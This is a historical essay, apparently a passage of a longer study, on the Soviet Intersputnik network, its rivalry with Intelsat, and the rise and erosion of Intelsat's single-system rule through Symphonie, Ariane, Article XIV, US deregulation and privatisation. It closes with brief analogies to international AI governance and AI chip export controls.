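The Soviet Union objected mainly to unequal voting. Moscow often denounced Intelsat as a capitalist venture controlled by American business, and hinted at a socialist system in which every member would have equal power. The founders had set everyone's quota by the same measure, expected telephone traffic, and the Soviet share was tiny because the country made few international calls. But that measure gave no weight to a country's abilities in space, which were the Soviet Union's main claim to importance.

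Soviet officials also objected to the aim of a single global commercial system, which they saw as hostile to any network outside Intelsat, including their own, Molniya. The first Molniya satellite reached orbit in April 1965, the same month as Early Bird.

Soviet officials also objected to the rule on who could join. Intelsat admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which shut out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China. The officials said the rule was obviously meant to exclude these countries. The Soviet Union belonged to the ITU and could have joined Intelsat, so on this point it was objecting on behalf of other communist governments.

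Later events suggest that these objections were not the whole explanation. The definitive arrangements of 1973 ended the American veto, but the Soviet Union still did not join. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an extract from a report printed for a US Senate committee in 1989, lists East Germany and North Korea among the countries that had become eligible for membership but had not joined. The Soviet Union did accept weighted voting in Inmarsat, where it took the second-largest stake. It would still have been a minor member of Intelsat, however, because votes there now depended on use of the satellites.

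### A network for domestic use

The Soviet Union also had little to gain from Intelsat. Intelsat mainly carried telephone calls across oceans, whereas the Soviet Union's biggest communications problem was its own size. The regions east of the Urals had few cables or radio relay lines that could carry television or large numbers of calls. The CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Satellite Communications* (1970) describes a network built mainly to send Moscow television to those regions.

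The receiving stations, called Orbita, went into service in 1967, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The network grew from 20 stations at the end of that year to 29 by mid-1970. Each could receive one television channel but could not transmit. Only the stations in Moscow and Vladivostok could both send and receive, and they carried telephone calls between the two cities. The analysts thought the government wanted television partly for propaganda and partly to make life in remote places less unattractive.

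The Soviet satellite programme would have cost an estimated 700 to 750 million dollars, including stations, if the United States had built it. Intelsat's founders had expected to spend 200 million on their satellites. Because the Soviet Union had already spent so much on a system designed for its own territory, it had less reason to pay for a share of Intelsat's, and its Eastern European allies exchanged too few international calls to change that.

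### Why Molniya could not serve the world

A Molniya satellite followed a long, narrow ellipse, tilted steeply to the equator. On such an orbit, a satellite moves slowly when it is far from the Earth and fast when it is close. Soviet engineers put the far end of the ellipse, about 40,000 kilometres up, above the northern hemisphere, so the satellite spent hours high over the north and then passed quickly over the south at a height of a few hundred kilometres.

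This suited a northern country. A geostationary satellite sits above the equator, so from the Soviet Arctic it appears very low in the sky, where hills can block it and its signal passes through more of the atmosphere. When Soviet planners divided their cities between a new Molniya and a planned geostationary satellite called Statsionar, they assigned the far northern ports of Murmansk and Archangelsk to Molniya and the Central Asian capitals Ashkhabad and Frunze to Statsionar.

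The orbit was expensive, though. Continuous service needed at least two satellites, and the Soviet Union used three or four. Each one repeatedly crossed the Van Allen radiation belts around the Earth, which damaged its equipment. Poor quality control probably shortened the satellites' lives further. Of the fourteen Molniyas launched by mid-1970, the CIA thought only the latest four or five still worked. Replacing one cost about 33 million dollars, including the rocket.

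Relying on Molniya satellites also limited which countries Moscow could recruit, because they covered only the northern hemisphere well. They could reach Cuba and Mongolia, but most of Africa, Asia and South America needed a geostationary satellite. The Soviet Union had given December 1970 as the probable launch date for its geostationary satellite, Statsionar, but the only Soviet rocket able to put it into position kept failing in tests, and the satellite was still on the ground in May 1972. So the Soviet Union could not yet offer a service to most of the newly independent countries whose loyalty both superpowers wanted.

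### From a draft to a treaty

Soviet officials first presented a plan for a rival organisation in April 1967, at a conference on space cooperation among socialist countries. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Cuba and Mongolia initialled the draft. Working groups met in Sofia that October and in Budapest the following June, where the Soviet delegation proposed building Intersputnik in three stages, without a timetable. Research and planning would come first, then tests with a few ground stations and Molniya satellites, and finally regular service, mainly through geostationary satellites.

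In August 1968 the Soviet Union and seven of its partners submitted the draft to the UN secretary-general, to circulate at a UN conference on outer space in Vienna. East Germany, which was not a UN member, was not among them. The draft invited every country to join and gave each member one vote. The CIA analysts called this rule an "eyecatcher", which seems right, since it was the most obvious difference from Intelsat and appealed most to countries with few telephones.

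That same month, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the proposal's sponsors. The occupation made the Soviet promise of equal votes hard to believe. The founding treaty, signed three years later, repeated the promise. Its preamble, as Mahulena Hosková (1995) notes in *Intersputnik*, refers to respect for sovereignty and "non-interference in the internal affairs" of states.

Working groups met in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Romania and Poland between December 1968 and June 1971, but produced few publicly visible results. In 1970 the CIA called Intersputnik a "paper tiger" that even Soviet officials rarely mentioned. The only Soviet-built ground station abroad was near Ulan Bator in Mongolia. Construction took nine months but began more than two years after the agreement. Cuba had been waiting almost five years for its station.

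The nine countries signed the agreement in Moscow in November 1971, and it took effect the following July. They took four and a half years to get from draft to signature, more than twice as long as Intelsat's founders had needed, even though the Soviet Union had no rival in the negotiations. Without a working service to offer, Moscow could not bring its allies to agreement quickly.

### Intersputnik and Intelsat in 1972

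When the CIA compared the two organisations in May 1972, Intersputnik barely existed outside its treaty.

| | Intersputnik | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9, all communist | 83 |
| Satellites | A prototype under test | 7 in working order |
| Earth stations | Not yet begun in most member countries | More than 50 |
| Votes in the governing body | One for each country | In proportion to investment |
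| Who could launch the satellites | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Each organisation depended on one country's rockets. But Intelsat's members had paid for its satellites and owned them jointly, and they had just negotiated a treaty that reduced American control. Intersputnik's members were to use Soviet satellites for free until the end of 1973 and lease channels after that. They had no investment that gave them leverage over the Soviet Union.

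The nine members were formally equal. Each sent one representative to the Board, which approved the satellite plans, allocated channels and set prices. The Board was supposed to seek unanimity but could decide by two-thirds, so any six members could outvote the other three. But even the other eight together could not have forced the Soviet Union to comply with a decision. According to Hosková, a member that rejected a decision and put its reservations in writing was not bound by it. The eight also could not have launched a satellite themselves.

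The CIA expected the Soviet Union to make all the important decisions in Intersputnik, and doubted that anyone but a Soviet official would become director general. Its analysts were not neutral, but they had judged Intelsat in the same way, focusing on the Board, which held the power, rather than the assemblies, where every country had one vote. Intersputnik's headquarters are in Moscow, and its last three directors general have been Russian.

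The Soviet Union gave up very little under equal voting, because control of the satellites mattered more than control of the Board. The United States had done the opposite in 1964, when it insisted on a majority in the committee although it already had the only rockets. That majority made American power more visible and gave Soviet officials their best argument against it.

### The hot line

Moscow's attitude to Intelsat softened while its own organisation was still taking shape. The clearest sign was a 1971 agreement to move the crisis hot line between the Soviet and American governments to satellites, using both countries' systems at once. The two governments had set up the line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, using cable and radio.

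Under the agreement, the Soviet Union would build an Intelsat-type earth station on its territory and communicate through Intelsat's satellites over the Atlantic, and the United States would build a Molniya-type station and communicate through Soviet satellites. The line could then survive a failure of either system. The two governments worded the agreement so that the Soviet Union could use Intelsat's equipment without dealing formally with Intelsat.

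The hot line came closest in this history to a safety measure between the rivals, since it was meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war. The two governments arranged it directly, without either joining the other's organisation. It was an easy case in some respects, because both governments wanted the connection to work, each could see at once whether it did, and neither had to give up a weapon or slow down a programme. Still, it shows that a rival outside the leader's body can accept a particular safeguard on its own merits.

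Soviet officials soon asked whether they could use the new earth station's spare capacity for commercial traffic, and what Intelsat's policy was towards non-members. The Soviet Union had already chosen radio frequencies that kept open the option of connecting to Intelsat. According to the CIA, 40 percent of the band planned for its new satellites overlapped with Intelsat's and the rest did not, so the Soviet Union could connect to Intelsat or work alone.

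In January 1984 the Soviet minister of communications invited the head of Intelsat to Moscow, and he visited in March 1985. An Intelsat official said that the Soviets had a draft agreement and that membership was pending. Later that year the two sides signed a memorandum that confirmed the Soviet Union's rights as a user without an ownership share and made it easier for the country to expand its use of the network. By 1989 the Soviet Union was sending observers to Intelsat's meetings but had still not joined. It joined in the early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending or already over.

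### Cheap television for the Third World

Intersputnik became more useful once the Soviet Union had geostationary satellites. By the mid-1980s there were three, which together covered every large inhabited region except central and western North America. The media scholar John Downing, in *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*, counts fourteen members in 1984, including Afghanistan, Laos, Vietnam and South Yemen. Other governments, including Algeria and Iraq, used the service without joining.

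Intersputnik's lower prices probably helped it compete with Intelsat. In 1981 Intelsat charged a ground station 2,500 gold francs, a unit used for international telecommunications, for the first ten minutes of television and 78 for each further minute. Intersputnik charged 990 and 28.2. An hour of television therefore cost 6,400 gold francs on Intelsat and 2,400 on Intersputnik. Soviet satellites also worked with cheaper ground stations, and the Soviet Union paid to build, launch and maintain the satellites. The low price was at least partly a subsidy, so it does not show that Intersputnik was more efficient.

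The Soviet Union sometimes provided satellite service for free. When a new American-built satellite failed in 1982, India lost at least 20 million dollars and the broadcasts it had planned. The Soviet Union gave it access to an Intersputnik satellite for nearly a year. Downing notes a dispute over how much of this capacity India was equipped to use, but thinks the gesture had obvious symbolic value.

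The CIA (1983) reported that Intersputnik had been competing for customers in the Third World since the late 1970s. It had won over governments friendly to Moscow, such as Angola, Grenada and Libya, but remained much smaller than Intelsat, which served more than 120 countries. A country that chose Intersputnik did not have to leave Intelsat permanently, since it could buy a little time on each.

### After the Soviet Union

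The political barrier had mostly gone by the early 1990s. The American news channel CNN had signed a contract in 1985 to relay Intersputnik television. In August 1992 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised two American companies, AT&T and IDB, to use Intersputnik alongside Intelsat for traffic between the United States and Russia. *Intersputnik* (Zhukov and Veshchunov, 1994) counts more than a hundred countries and companies among the organisation's users by September 1994, including some in the United States, Britain and Japan. Veshchunov was Intersputnik's legal expert, and the paper reads partly as an advertisement, but it also describes signed cooperation agreements with Intelsat and Inmarsat.

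Intersputnik began to copy Intelsat's voting rules. It needed new satellites and could no longer rely on Moscow to pay for them, so it sought investment from telecommunications companies. The Board would keep one vote for each country and set general policy. A new Operations Committee of seventeen members, with thirteen seats for the largest investors, would handle most of the business. Its members' votes would be weighted by investment, up to a limit of 25 percent each. A decision would need two-thirds of the weighted votes and at least half of the members present.

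This was Intelsat's formula with a lower cap on votes. Equal voting had been the Soviet Union's main argument against Intelsat, and it remained Intersputnik's rule for everyday decisions while one government paid for the satellites. When Intersputnik needed substantial funding from its members, it offered larger investors more votes, as the Americans had in 1964. The amendments creating the new class of investors took effect in November 2002, after Intelsat had become a private company.

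Intersputnik's membership held up better than might have been expected. Ukraine left when it joined Intelsat, and Slovakia also withdrew. Germany stayed on, having inherited East Germany's place. Several former Soviet republics applied to join, partly to get international connections that bypassed the overloaded exchange in Moscow. Intersputnik had 22 members in 1994 and 26 in 2021, when its newsletter, *New Horizons*, marked the fiftieth anniversary. India had joined by then and Ukraine had rejoined, judging by the list in Intersputnik's *Signatories*.

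Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reversed the trend. Germany gave notice on 24 April 2023 and left three months later, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung des Intersputnik-Gesetzes* (2024), a bill to repeal the German law on Intersputnik. Poland's parliament voted unanimously to leave in December 2024, and its president signed the formal withdrawal on 30 January 2025. Notes from Poland (2024) reports that the president's office cited advice against cooperating with Russian representatives, but also said that Poland had not used Intersputnik for many years, so Poland lost no service it was using.

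Intersputnik has outlasted the Soviet Union, which created it, and the Intelsat consortium, which it opposed. It had 24 member governments in May 2026, and some NATO countries are still members. Thirteen governments sent delegations to that year's meeting in Kyrgyzstan, which elected a Czech to chair the audit commission. The head of ITSO, the intergovernmental body left over from Intelsat's privatisation, gave a welcome speech calling for the two organisations to work together.

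### What the Soviet absence cost

Intelsat lost little business by going without the Soviet Union. Under the negotiators' own formula, the Soviet Union would have contributed half a percent of the cost, or $1 million of the first $200 million. According to Time, Intelsat had four satellites and linked 62 nations when the Soviet Union announced its plans for Intersputnik in 1968. By 1972 it had grown to 83 members, and none is known to have left for Intersputnik in those years.

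Intelsat did lose some potential members. The CIA suggested in 1970 that Intersputnik was useful to Moscow even while inactive, because it probably kept the other communist countries from applying to Intelsat. Poland joined Intelsat only in 1993, which is consistent with this. These countries had little international traffic, so the loss was mostly political. Intelsat claimed to serve the whole world but had no members in much of Eastern Europe.

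Intersputnik also affected how Americans treated their allies. In November 1968 the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management argued in *INTELSAT Conference* (1968) against launching satellites for countries that wanted separate systems, partly on the grounds that a looser policy would help Intersputnik. The office expected a Soviet satellite over the Indian Ocean that could reach 90 percent of the Soviet population, as well as India, Egypt and Cambodia, though the Soviet Union was years away from launching one. Fear of Intersputnik therefore strengthened the case for refusing European requests, but the same officials also wanted to protect Intelsat for its own sake.

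Smaller members may have gained a little, because one American argument for giving up the veto was that doing so might attract Soviet bloc countries. This was at most a supporting argument, since other members wanted the veto gone for their own reasons.

On this evidence, Intersputnik was nearly harmless because it was weak. It had no satellite of its own for most of its first decade, could not reach the countries it most wanted to impress, and later competed through subsidies. Intelsat could treat it as a small competitor and eventually as a partner.

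But Intelsat was also the leader's main attempt to bring the world into one satellite system, and the Soviet Union, the other leading space power, joined only when its rivalry with the leader had ended. In the two decades after the hot line agreement, it used Intelsat's satellites, asked about using them commercially and sent observers to meetings, but did not accept an owner's obligations. Neither better voting rules nor an open invitation persuaded it to join. Intelsat's history therefore gives little support to the hope that a successful body will gradually attract the leader's chief rival.

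The two conclusions are compatible because Intelsat's service did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Although Intersputnik was weak, the Soviet Union itself had a working satellite network in 1972 and the rockets to replace it. If the technology had been dangerous, Intersputnik's size would have mattered much less than what the Soviet Union could build at home. The same caution applies to judging China by WAICO's membership.

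## How long the single-system rule lasted

Intelsat's central rule was that the world should share one commercial satellite network, and Intersputnik was too weak to threaten it. Intelsat's own members did more to undermine the rule, and the United States, which had wanted it most, eventually abandoned it. This is the best test of lock-in in Intelsat's history, because the Americans meant the single system to outlast their majority.

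The rule never had much legal force. In July 1964 the American delegation proposed that each member promise not to take part in any commercial satellite system except Intelsat. In *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, Hadar (1991) reports that the Europeans called this clause unnecessary because they had already said they would not join a separate system. The Americans withdrew it, and the agreement mentioned the single system only as an aim in its preamble. Hadar thinks the Europeans wanted to stay free to build their own system in case the later negotiations failed.

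The national-interest exception in the 1962 Act also allowed the United States to depart from the single-system rule. Senator Frank Church, whose proposed amendment led to the exception, had in mind a case where Comsat charged too much or offered too little.

### Withholding rockets

Because the treaty did not forbid separate systems, the United States tried to prevent them by controlling the technology. No other country could yet put a satellite into geostationary orbit, so a government that wanted its own system needed American rockets. President Johnson approved the policy that September in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). Under the policy's original terms, the United States would not give help that significantly encouraged other countries to develop communications satellites. A country that received help had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's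 rules.

A July 1967 revision gave officials more discretion. They could refuse technology that was critical to building a satellite system if the other country would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. The policy covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing methods and launches. It left out earth stations, which Intelsat wanted its members to build, and the technical information Intelsat had to share with them. Officials did not have to accept the other country's account of its intentions, and they could enforce their decisions by refusing export licences. The White House also kept the right to set up separate American satellites for special government needs or in the national interest.

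Many American officials disliked the policy. James Webb, the head of NASA, called it a "political irritant" to the Europeans. A 1966 NASA paper warned that Intelsat's health depended on its main members feeling that they were "partners and not puppets". Edward Welsh, of the Space Council, expected regional systems to appear whatever Washington did. He predicted that if the United States did not encourage them to join Intelsat, Intelsat itself would break up.

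These doubts led the United States to offer help to ELDO, the European Launcher Development Organization, which seven governments had set up to build a rocket. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, proposed assistance that would make Europeans want to keep the organisation going (Rostow, 1966, *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*). His offer stayed within the 1965 policy and a separate policy against spreading missile technology, and was partly meant to keep French money and engineers busy with civilian rockets instead of nuclear missiles. The Americans offered to sell ELDO several kinds of rocket, but when it asked for technical comments on its plans for a more powerful upper stage, NASA avoided answering.

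By November 1968 the officials closest to Intelsat saw launches as their last means of control. James O'Connell, who ran the Office of Telecommunications Management, wrote that no nation could set up a regional system without launch services, and that launches were the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. He feared that large users would design satellites for themselves and serve small countries only when it suited them. The global system was still modest, with 23 earth stations in 14 countries according to his office's *The United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite* (1968).

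Canada made the policy hard to apply. It wanted the United States to launch a satellite that would serve only Canadians, which hardly threatened a global network. But O'Connell's office expected that if the United States agreed, France would ask for the same treatment. If Washington then limited launches to satellites that served a single country, the French would complain that the Americans and Canadians had rigged the rules. France also wanted Intelsat to coordinate three regional systems, one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia. O'Connell thought France expected to dominate the system for Europe and Africa.

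### Symphonie

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to merge their satellite projects into one, called Symphonie. They planned two satellites over the Atlantic, each able to carry two television channels or several hundred telephone channels. These would have less capacity than Intelsat's newest satellites, which carried 1,200 telephone channels, but their antennas would reach Europe, the Middle East, most of Africa and parts of the Americas. Two founding members of Intelsat were therefore building a possible competitor to it.

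According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the two governments wanted to catch up in aerospace technology and win more of Intelsat's contracts, and France also wanted more influence with the superpowers and with poorer countries. The project seems to have helped with contracts before its first satellite flew. Firms outside the United States, mostly in Western Europe, had no share of the work on Intelsat's first satellite and 6 percent on its third generation, but at least 28 percent on its fourth.

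Symphonie was officially an experiment, which made it easier to ask for American help. But early in 1968 a French official said that the satellite would go into regular service if the tests succeeded. Later that year the same official said that the sponsors had dropped this plan but might build a working system afterwards. By 1969 France was asking how Washington would react if Symphonie carried calls between African countries. American suspicion was therefore reasonable, although the US embassy in Paris doubted that even France had decided what the satellite was for.

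In October 1968, in reply to a request, NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree on the project's "experimental character", which ruled out regular commercial or government traffic. The French official in charge of satellite affairs told American diplomats that he was generally pleased with the reply but found this definition too narrow. Symphonie's directors took it to mean that the United States would not launch a later satellite meant for regular service, and chose to rely on ELDO's planned rocket, Europa II.

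Europa II could lift only about 400 pounds into geostationary orbit, so the designers cut the number of transmitting antennas from three to two. In 1970 France and West Germany failed to buy several important components from American manufacturers. According to the CIA, the estimated cost rose from 40 million dollars in 1967 to almost 130 million in 1970, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The rule that French and German firms must get equal work caused some of the delay, so American restrictions were not the only problem.

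Europa II exploded soon after its launch in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany then asked both superpowers to launch their Symphonie satellites. The Soviet Union was willing but could not do so before 1976. In June 1974 the two European governments accepted American terms, confirming that Symphonie was experimental and agreeing to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever went into regular service. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* adds that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

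### Did the American terms produce Ariane?

The United States succeeded in using its control of launches to restrict Symphonie, but Europe had already decided to build a better rocket before the 1974 agreement. On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten countries approved the launcher later called Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by ArianeGroup, which makes the rocket, traces the decision to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, similarly argued that the Ariane programme could never have won approval if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

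Historians generally accept that American policy influenced the decision, but many see it as one cause among several. Europe's rocket programme was older than the policy, since governments signed the ELDO agreement in 1962. Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, stresses the commercial value of satellites, French concern for prestige and a wish to break the American monopoly. The failure of Europa II then forced governments to choose between a better rocket and dependence on the United States. France, West Germany and Belgium had warned in 1970 that they would build a European launcher even if the others refused.

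The European governments also disagreed about whether to build their own launcher. Only France and Belgium supported one throughout. Britain thought it cheaper to buy American launches, and West Germany lost interest after Europa II failed. In July 1973 the governments agreed on a package that included the Ariane launcher, a maritime satellite for Britain, and Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, for West Germany. The outcome was uncertain until the last moment.

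The United States had meanwhile weakened its offers. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that Washington would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against it, regardless of how the United States voted. The Europeans took this to mean that a two-thirds majority would have to oppose them. If all 77 Intelsat members voted, 26 votes in favour would have been enough. In February 1971 Johnson explained that two-thirds would have to vote in favour, which raised the number to 52. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change.

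Johnson sent fuller terms that September to replace the October offer. In his letter, printed in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, he acknowledged that launchers were the Europeans' greatest concern. He no longer tied launches to a European contribution to the space shuttle, but he kept the two-thirds requirement. A European government could reasonably conclude that it should not plan a satellite network around a promise that had changed so much in eleven months.

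Lebeau's claim probably goes too far, because France would have wanted its own rocket even without the American conditions. But France could not pay for it alone, and the conditions gave French officials a good argument for persuading reluctant partners. The conditions probably mattered more for winning over those partners than as the original motive.

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 and made its first commercial flight in May 1984. Intelsat became a major customer. Arianespace's *Launchkit SES Astra 1L*, for a 2007 launch, states that Ariane had launched more than 60 percent of the Intelsat satellites then in service. So the American policy delayed European competition for some years, then helped create a supplier that made the policy unworkable. American controls on AI chips risk the same result.

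### The compromise in Article XIV

While these arguments over launches continued, Intelsat's members were rewriting its treaty. The Europeans wanted the right to build regional systems, and the Americans wanted to prevent such systems or at least make Intelsat's decisions binding. Technical objections had weakened by then because experience had shown that satellite systems could probably avoid interfering with each other's signals. The main worry was that regional systems would take Intelsat's traffic.

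Competition threatened Intelsat because the 1971 treaty required it to charge every user the same rate for the same kind of service. Suppose that 1,000 circuits on busy routes cost 1 unit each to provide, and 100 circuits on quiet routes cost 4 units each. The total is 1,400 units for 1,100 circuits, so Intelsat has to charge everyone about 1.27 per circuit. A competitor can charge 1.10 on the busy routes and still make a profit. If it takes half of that traffic, Intelsat has to recover 900 units from 600 circuits, and its price rises to 1.50, which drives away more customers. Users on the quiet routes, often in poor countries, would pay the higher rates.

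Article XIV allowed separate systems but required members to consult Intelsat first. According to the United Nations text, the test depended on the kind of system.

| Separate system for | Body to consult | What Intelsat examined |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public service | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public service | Assembly of Parties | Technical compatibility, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and whether members could still link up directly through it |
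| Specialised services, such as weather observation | Assembly of Parties | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | None | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to give its view, which was only a recommendation. The Assembly could expel a member that broke an obligation under the treaty, but the clearest obligation here was to consult. Another clause required members to act consistently with the preamble, which still named a single global system as the aim. A determined majority might have argued that setting up a harmful separate system broke that clause, but a government that had consulted Intelsat and then ignored its advice would have had a good defence.

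The treaty did not define "significant economic harm" or say what counted as a region. France thought a region could include countries that shared a language and a history, such as France and French-speaking Africa. In 1971 American officials studied a proposed European system that would carry calls within Europe and only television to a wider area stretching to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. They judged that it would cause "measurable, but not significant" harm to Intelsat, though they would oppose it if it carried more than television to the wider area. On this reading, a regional system was acceptable as long as it stayed out of the long-distance telephone business.

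The compromise gave the United States less than it had wanted, but Intelsat kept some power. For a few more years, until Europe had Ariane, governments still needed American rockets to launch their satellites. Washington made launches conditional on Intelsat's findings, which gave Article XIV a force that its text lacked.

### The systems brought to Intelsat

The first separate systems were domestic. The United States launched Canada's Anik satellite in November 1972, four years after O'Connell worried about the precedent, and Indonesia's Palapa in July 1976. The test of economic harm did not apply to either satellite as long as it served only one country.

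Regional systems followed. Palapa began to serve Indonesia's neighbours in Southeast Asia. Members of the Arab League founded Arabsat in 1976, and Western European telephone administrations founded Eutelsat the next year. In the mid-1980s essay *INTELSAT*, Pelton reports that Intelsat successfully coordinated all three under the treaty. There is no sign that any government dropped a planned system because Intelsat found against it.

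This does not prove that consultation had no effect, because governments may have trimmed their plans before submitting them. The regional systems also carried mainly traffic within a region, much of which would otherwise have gone by land, and demand was growing quickly enough for Intelsat to lose some traffic without shrinking. But the people judging the harm were not neutral and were always likely to approve the systems. Many of the agencies that owned Eutelsat also owned shares of Intelsat, and every government that voted on one regional system might want approval for its own.

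By the early 1980s the rule had therefore come to allow regional networks whose owners asked permission, and several operated alongside the global one. It still protected Intelsat's long routes across the oceans, and a poor country could still reach most of the world through a single earth station at the common price.

### The United States authorises competitors

A change in American policy ended Intelsat's privileged position. After several American companies applied to compete with Intelsat across the oceans, President Reagan formally determined on 28 November 1984 that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. Congress had written this exception into the 1962 Act, so he needed no new law to reverse the policy that the Act had served.

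The administration allowed the new systems to sell or lease capacity for private use, such as a company's internal network, but barred them from connecting to the public telephone system. At least one foreign government also had to authorise each system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat under Article XIV. The United States thus followed the consultation procedure but gave up the single system that the procedure was meant to protect.

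Many other members objected. Pelton, then an Intelsat official, counts more than seventy countries that sent letters or diplomatic notes to American agencies about unilateral approval of private systems. Many of them said that if the United States wanted a different Intelsat, it should ask the members to change the treaty. Pelton found it ironic that the country with the most influence over Intelsat's original design now wanted to change it.

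Pelton also thought the economic case was weak. Allowing for inflation, Intelsat's charges had fallen to about a twentieth of their 1965 level, and they made up 8 percent or less of what a customer typically paid for an international circuit. Most of the money went to the telephone companies at either end, and the US government could bring in competition among its own companies without breaking up the shared satellite system. Pelton had an obvious interest in defending his employer, but his argument is a good one for telephone prices. It is weaker for new services, which established companies had less reason to introduce quickly.

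The deregulators had a serious complaint about those companies. As Pelton himself explained decades later in Quest, American regulators generally let telephone companies earn a percentage of what they had invested, so more spending meant more profit. Comsat worked under similar rules. Competition would give satellite companies a reason to keep costs down and look for customers the telephone companies had neglected, such as broadcasters and firms with offices in several countries.

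PanAmSat was the first private company to get a satellite into service. It found its first foreign partner in Peru, completed the consultation with Intelsat and aimed much of its service at Latin America. According to Arianespace (2005), PanAmSat's first satellite flew on the first Ariane 4 rocket in June 1988. The American company thus began competing with Intelsat using a rocket that Europe had built partly because the United States had protected Intelsat from competitors.

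Cables probably did Intelsat more damage than PanAmSat did. By Pelton's estimate, Intelsat carried about two-thirds of transoceanic telephone and data traffic in the mid-1980s. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, TAT-8, opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 telephone calls at once, roughly ten times as many as the best copper cable before it. Fibre also avoided the delay that callers notice when they talk through geostationary satellites. Article XIV did not apply to cables because it covered only facilities in space. Many of Intelsat's owners were telephone companies that also owned the new cables, so they had little reason to protect Intelsat from the competition.

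### The ORBIT Act and privatisation

During the 1990s the United States lifted the limits on connecting private satellites to the public telephone network, and Intelsat made its test of economic harm easier to pass. Competitors still complained about Intelsat's tax and legal privileges. Many of Intelsat's owners were also the national telephone companies that decided which satellite operators could enter their markets.

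Congress responded with the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act, which President Clinton signed in March 2000. The act required the FCC to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless Intelsat became an independent commercial company by a 2001 deadline. Intelsat had to give up its immunities and sell shares to the public so that its former owners would lose control.

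The United States, which had used its control over rockets to defend the single system in 1965, used the size of its market in 2000 to finish dismantling it. This probably did more to decide when Intelsat privatised than whether it did, because its members had already agreed in 1999 to privatise, and many were selling their own national telephone companies. Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company on 18 July 2001, and the members' telephone companies exchanged their investments for shares.

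Congress postponed the deadline for Intelsat's public sale of shares more than once, then dropped the requirement when private investors offered to buy the whole company, which they did in January 2005. In 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the competitor that the US government had licensed to challenge it, although by then both companies faced competition from other satellite operators and many cables.

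Parts of the 1962 Act also lapsed. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American statutes, lists the president's duties to review the satellite system and supervise Comsat's foreign relationships among the provisions that ended on 15 April 2005.

### What survived

Privatisation worried governments whose countries had few other international links. A private owner might raise prices on routes with little traffic or move satellites to richer markets. The members therefore kept a small treaty organisation, now called ITSO, which owns no satellites and has a permanent staff of only a few people. Its job is to see that the company keeps its promises to maintain global coverage, serve countries that depend on it and give all users access without discrimination.

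The second and most concrete promise was that customers in poor or poorly connected countries could sign contracts that guaranteed them capacity and protected them from price increases for up to twelve years after privatisation, until 2013 at the latest. The organisation also kept a claim over the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat had used as a public body. The company could use them only while it honoured its promises, and the American and British governments registered them on the company's behalf.

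These arrangements protected the poorest users for a time, and the satellites kept working. It is hard to say how much of this was due to ITSO, because the company had its own reasons to keep customers and new cables were reaching many of the same countries. The guarantee was also designed to be temporary. Once the contracts ran out, only a general duty to provide coverage and access remained, which is much harder to enforce than a price.

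ITSO found its own powers too weak. After private investors loaded Intelsat with debt, ITSO worried that a bankruptcy could leave a new owner free of the promises, so it asked the FCC to write them into the company's American licences. The FCC did so in 2008. Intelsat did go bankrupt in 2020, and continued its service throughout. But an organisation of well over a hundred governments had needed the regulator of one of them to enforce its agreement, and a future American government could take a different view.

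### Power, habit and the leader's choice

The strict version of the rule lasted seven years, until the 1971 treaty allowed regional systems. The softer version lasted another thirteen, until Reagan's decision. The timing suggests that the rule did not simply follow power, weakening only because other countries learned to build and launch satellites. The United States accepted regional systems eight years before Ariane flew, and it authorised competitors while American firms still led the industry.

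Power explains some of the story. In 1971 the Americans still needed foreign earth stations, and European plans for satellites made the threat of separate systems more believable. Lipscy's argument about competition fits the 1990s but 1984 less well, because the United States deliberately created some of that competition, four years before the first transatlantic fibre cable. The push came mainly from changing American ideas about regulation and from companies that wanted to enter the market.

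Ikenberry's argument that institutions can restrain a leader is stronger on procedure. The Reagan administration limited what the new systems could carry, required a foreign partner and consulted Intelsat, and seventeen years passed before privatisation. A leader with no treaty could have moved faster. But the treaty did not stop the United States from reversing the single-system policy at its centre, over the objections of more than seventy countries. The United States needed only a presidential finding to break the rule, whereas the other members had needed American rockets, so the bargain restrained them more than the leader on the question that mattered most.

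The promise to poorly connected countries may have fared better than the single-system rule because of voting rights. In the 1980s, countries that opposed private systems could only object, because the Assembly's findings on separate systems were recommendations. Privatising Intelsat in 2000 required a treaty amendment, which needed the consent of at least two-thirds of the member states, and most members were outside the rich world. Those governments probably got their guarantee because the larger members could not privatise Intelsat without them.

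## Whether safety rules last better than commercial ones

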